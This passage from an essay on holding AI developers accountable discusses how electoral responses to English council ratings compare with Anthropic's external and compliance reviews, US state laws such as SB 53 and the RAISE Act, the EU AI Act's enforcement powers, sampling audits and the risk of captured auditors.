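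Voters responded to published results in at least one case. From 2002 the Audit Commission, an independent body, rated each of the larger English councils in one of five categories, from poor to excellent. Half of the rating came from performance data and half from inspectors' judgement of whether the council could improve. According to the government's count in Hansard (2003), 45 per cent of weak and poor councils changed political control at the first elections, compared with 29 per cent of good and excellent ones.

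That comparison does not account for which party ran each council or how safe its majority was. In *Public Management at the Ballot Box*, James and John (2007) controlled for local taxes, the local economy and whether the council's ruling party was also in government nationally. They also controlled for changes in an unpublicised measure of performance, which helps to separate the effect of the published rating from that of bad services. Parties running councils in the lowest category lost a substantial share of the vote, but those running councils in the highest category made no similar gain.

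Boyne, James and colleagues, in *Democracy and Government Performance* (2009), extended the work to later elections, with 276 results from 134 councils. By then the Audit Commission was awarding stars, from zero to four. Boyne and colleagues compared each council with itself at other elections, which removes lasting differences such as poverty or a strong local party:

| Rating before the election | Ruling party's share of the vote, compared with a two-star council |
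|---|---|
| Zero or one star | 3.4 points lower |
| Three or four stars | 0.5 points higher, which could easily be chance |

The loss of 3.4 points (plausible range about 1 to 6) would be enough to decide a close contest. A party that would have won by 45 per cent to 41 would lose by 41.6 to 44.4 if all the lost votes went to its main rival.

Voters seem to have reacted to the simple label rather than the details. Boyne and colleagues found no relationship between votes and the detailed score for services, one of the two parts of the rating, or between votes and residents' reported satisfaction. In experiments described in *Performance Measures and Democracy*, people who received information about their council's good or bad performance changed their opinion of its services, but the information had no evident direct effect on how they intended to vote. Real elections may differ because opposition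 parties can campaign on a bad rating, although neither study shows that this happened.

This kind of pressure helps eliminate the worst performance, but it gives a council with two stars no electoral reason to aim for four. An AI developer does not face voters, and its customers and investors may be less attentive than an opposition party in a marginal council. Investors hardly reacted when companies missed their 2020 climate targets. An independent check on a developer will probably have more effect if it includes a clear verdict that a regulator, a board or a large customer has to respond to.

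### Who could check an AI developer

The table compares four ways of checking a developer, which differ in how much the checker can see and how much the checker depends on the company. The entries for Anthropic's two reviews come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Type of check | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | What the checker may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
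| Outside scorecard | The checker's own funders | The checker | Published documents and any survey answers | Anything |
| External review of a Risk Report | The policy does not say | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | The report with almost nothing removed | Everything except confidential information |
| Yearly compliance review | Anthropic, which commissions it | Anthropic | The policy does not say | The policy does not say |
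| Embedded evaluators | Not settled | Not settled | Work inside the company, to an extent not settled | Not settled |

Scorecards are the most independent check, but they can be based only on what companies disclose. An external reviewer at Anthropic sees much more. Anthropic promises to redact only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it expects to answer some follow-up questions. The reviewer then writes a public report on whether Anthropic gave enough information, how strong its reasoning was, where the reviewer disagrees and how the company could reduce the risks. Reviewers may also criticise how Anthropic treated them. Because a Risk Report has to discuss missed Roadmap goals, a reviewer could dispute the company's grades too.

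The policy obliges Anthropic to obtain such a review only when two conditions hold together:

1. The Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model. This means one that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one linked to a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research.
2. The public version omits so much that an outside reader could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with its conclusions.

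Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. The second is met if any one of the chief executive, the board, the official responsible for the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks it is. The trust, a separate oversight body at the company, can also ask for a review of any Risk Report.

Under these conditions, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on a model that can help people make biological weapons but cannot automate AI research. Outsiders would have good reason to want a second opinion, but the policy would not require an outside review unless the trust asked for one. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside reviews, and calls the practice an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it.

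A required review may also come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it. By then the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy have normally approved it. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

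The compliance review is due roughly once a year, regardless of how capable the company's models are. It checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, and the policy says it will not focus on "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published an update on its red-teaming goal, but would probably not be asked to judge whether the automated system did better than the people in the bug bounty.

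Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic pledged to accept in September 2026, could fill part of this gap. Someone who works inside the company can watch tests take place and may notice if the final report leaves one out, whereas a reviewer who receives only the finished report has to know what to ask about. How much embedded evaluators achieve will depend on their terms, particularly whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission and whether the company can remove them for doing so. Outsiders can check for both in Anthropic's proposal, due in December 2026.

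Employees are another check, and they have often been the first to reveal a problem, as with the altered ambulance times and OpenAI's promise of computing power. Anthropic says it will show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, accept anonymous reports that it has broken its policy, and protect the people who make them. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. If the company confirms a report that involves a serious safety risk, it must tell its board but can choose whether to tell the public.

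### What each check would establish

A checker can ask whether a company's statements are true, whether the company followed its own plan, or whether the plan is good enough. Suppose a developer plans to test every new model for two days and reports that it has done so. Inspecting the test logs would show whether the report is true and the developer kept to its plan, but not whether two days is long enough to find a dangerous ability.

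| Check | Are the statements true? | Did the company follow its plan? | Is the plan good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compliance review | In part | Yes, for procedures | No |
| External review of a Risk Report | Only as far as the report and the company's answers reveal | In part | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The EU's AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether the developer has complied. The state's attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. But developers write their own frameworks, so a company with a weak plan could obey the law by carrying it out and describing it honestly.

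An outsider also has to know which document the law applies to. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, because the Act defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy does not use. Breaking that policy therefore does not automatically breach the Act.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Audits could make the other duties easier to enforce, because officials can't punish a false statement until somebody discovers it is false. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors may examine the original records and whether they have to judge the framework itself or only whether the company followed it.

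The European Commission has the widest powers. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a provider can break the law by having a poor plan. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with the American agencies, the effect of these powers will depend largely on how often the Commission uses them.

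### Secrecy, cost and captured auditors

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, since it could help thieves or competitors. These reasons justify limiting what a checker publishes much more than limiting what the checker sees. Anthropic's external reviewers may read the redacted passages, and they must say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to a disagreement with the company.

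A reviewer can often report a result without revealing the confidential data behind it. Anthropic treats the cost and size of its models as confidential, and other developers probably do too. An auditor of OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team could have kept the total amount of computing power secret and still announced that the team had received, say, 4 per cent of it instead of the promised 20. The public would have had to trust the auditor, but the answer would have come from someone who had seen the records.

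The National Audit Office objected to the cost of checking every department's targets, but an auditor could check far fewer and still discourage false reporting. Suppose each reported result has a one in five chance of being audited, and departments don't know in advance which ones the auditor will choose. If a department falsifies five results, there is a 67 per cent chance that the auditor will examine at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵).

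Checking a sample can also reduce the work on each result, though a small sample may be too imprecise. For example, the ambulance service reported reaching 76 per cent of calls in time when the true figure was 72.5 per cent. A random sample of 400 calls would give an estimate accurate to within about four percentage points, so it might not expose the error. With 1,600 calls, the margin would be about two points, which would usually be enough to expose it.

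Money should be less of a problem for AI developers, because there are only a few large ones and each has a short list of goals. Finding reviewers may be harder. They have to understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and many of the people who do are current or former employees of AI developers.

That shortage makes it harder to avoid captured auditors, who go easy on a company because they depend on it, for example for another contract next year. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewing organisations with a financial interest in the company, and people with a financial interest or close personal relationships there. It also says reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. The word "entirely" is weak, because an organisation that earned 80 per cent of its income from AI developers would still have a lot to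 lose by offending them.

It would be safer if developers paid into a common fund and a regulator or another independent body assigned the reviewers. A company then couldn't reward a lenient reviewer with more work or punish a strict one. Anthropic's arrangement is only partly independent, because the trust has to approve the reviewers but the company selects them. Until there is a better system, readers can look at a reviewer's record. Approval is weak evidence if it comes from an organisation that has reviewed ten reports from the companies that pay it and has never seriously disagreed with one.
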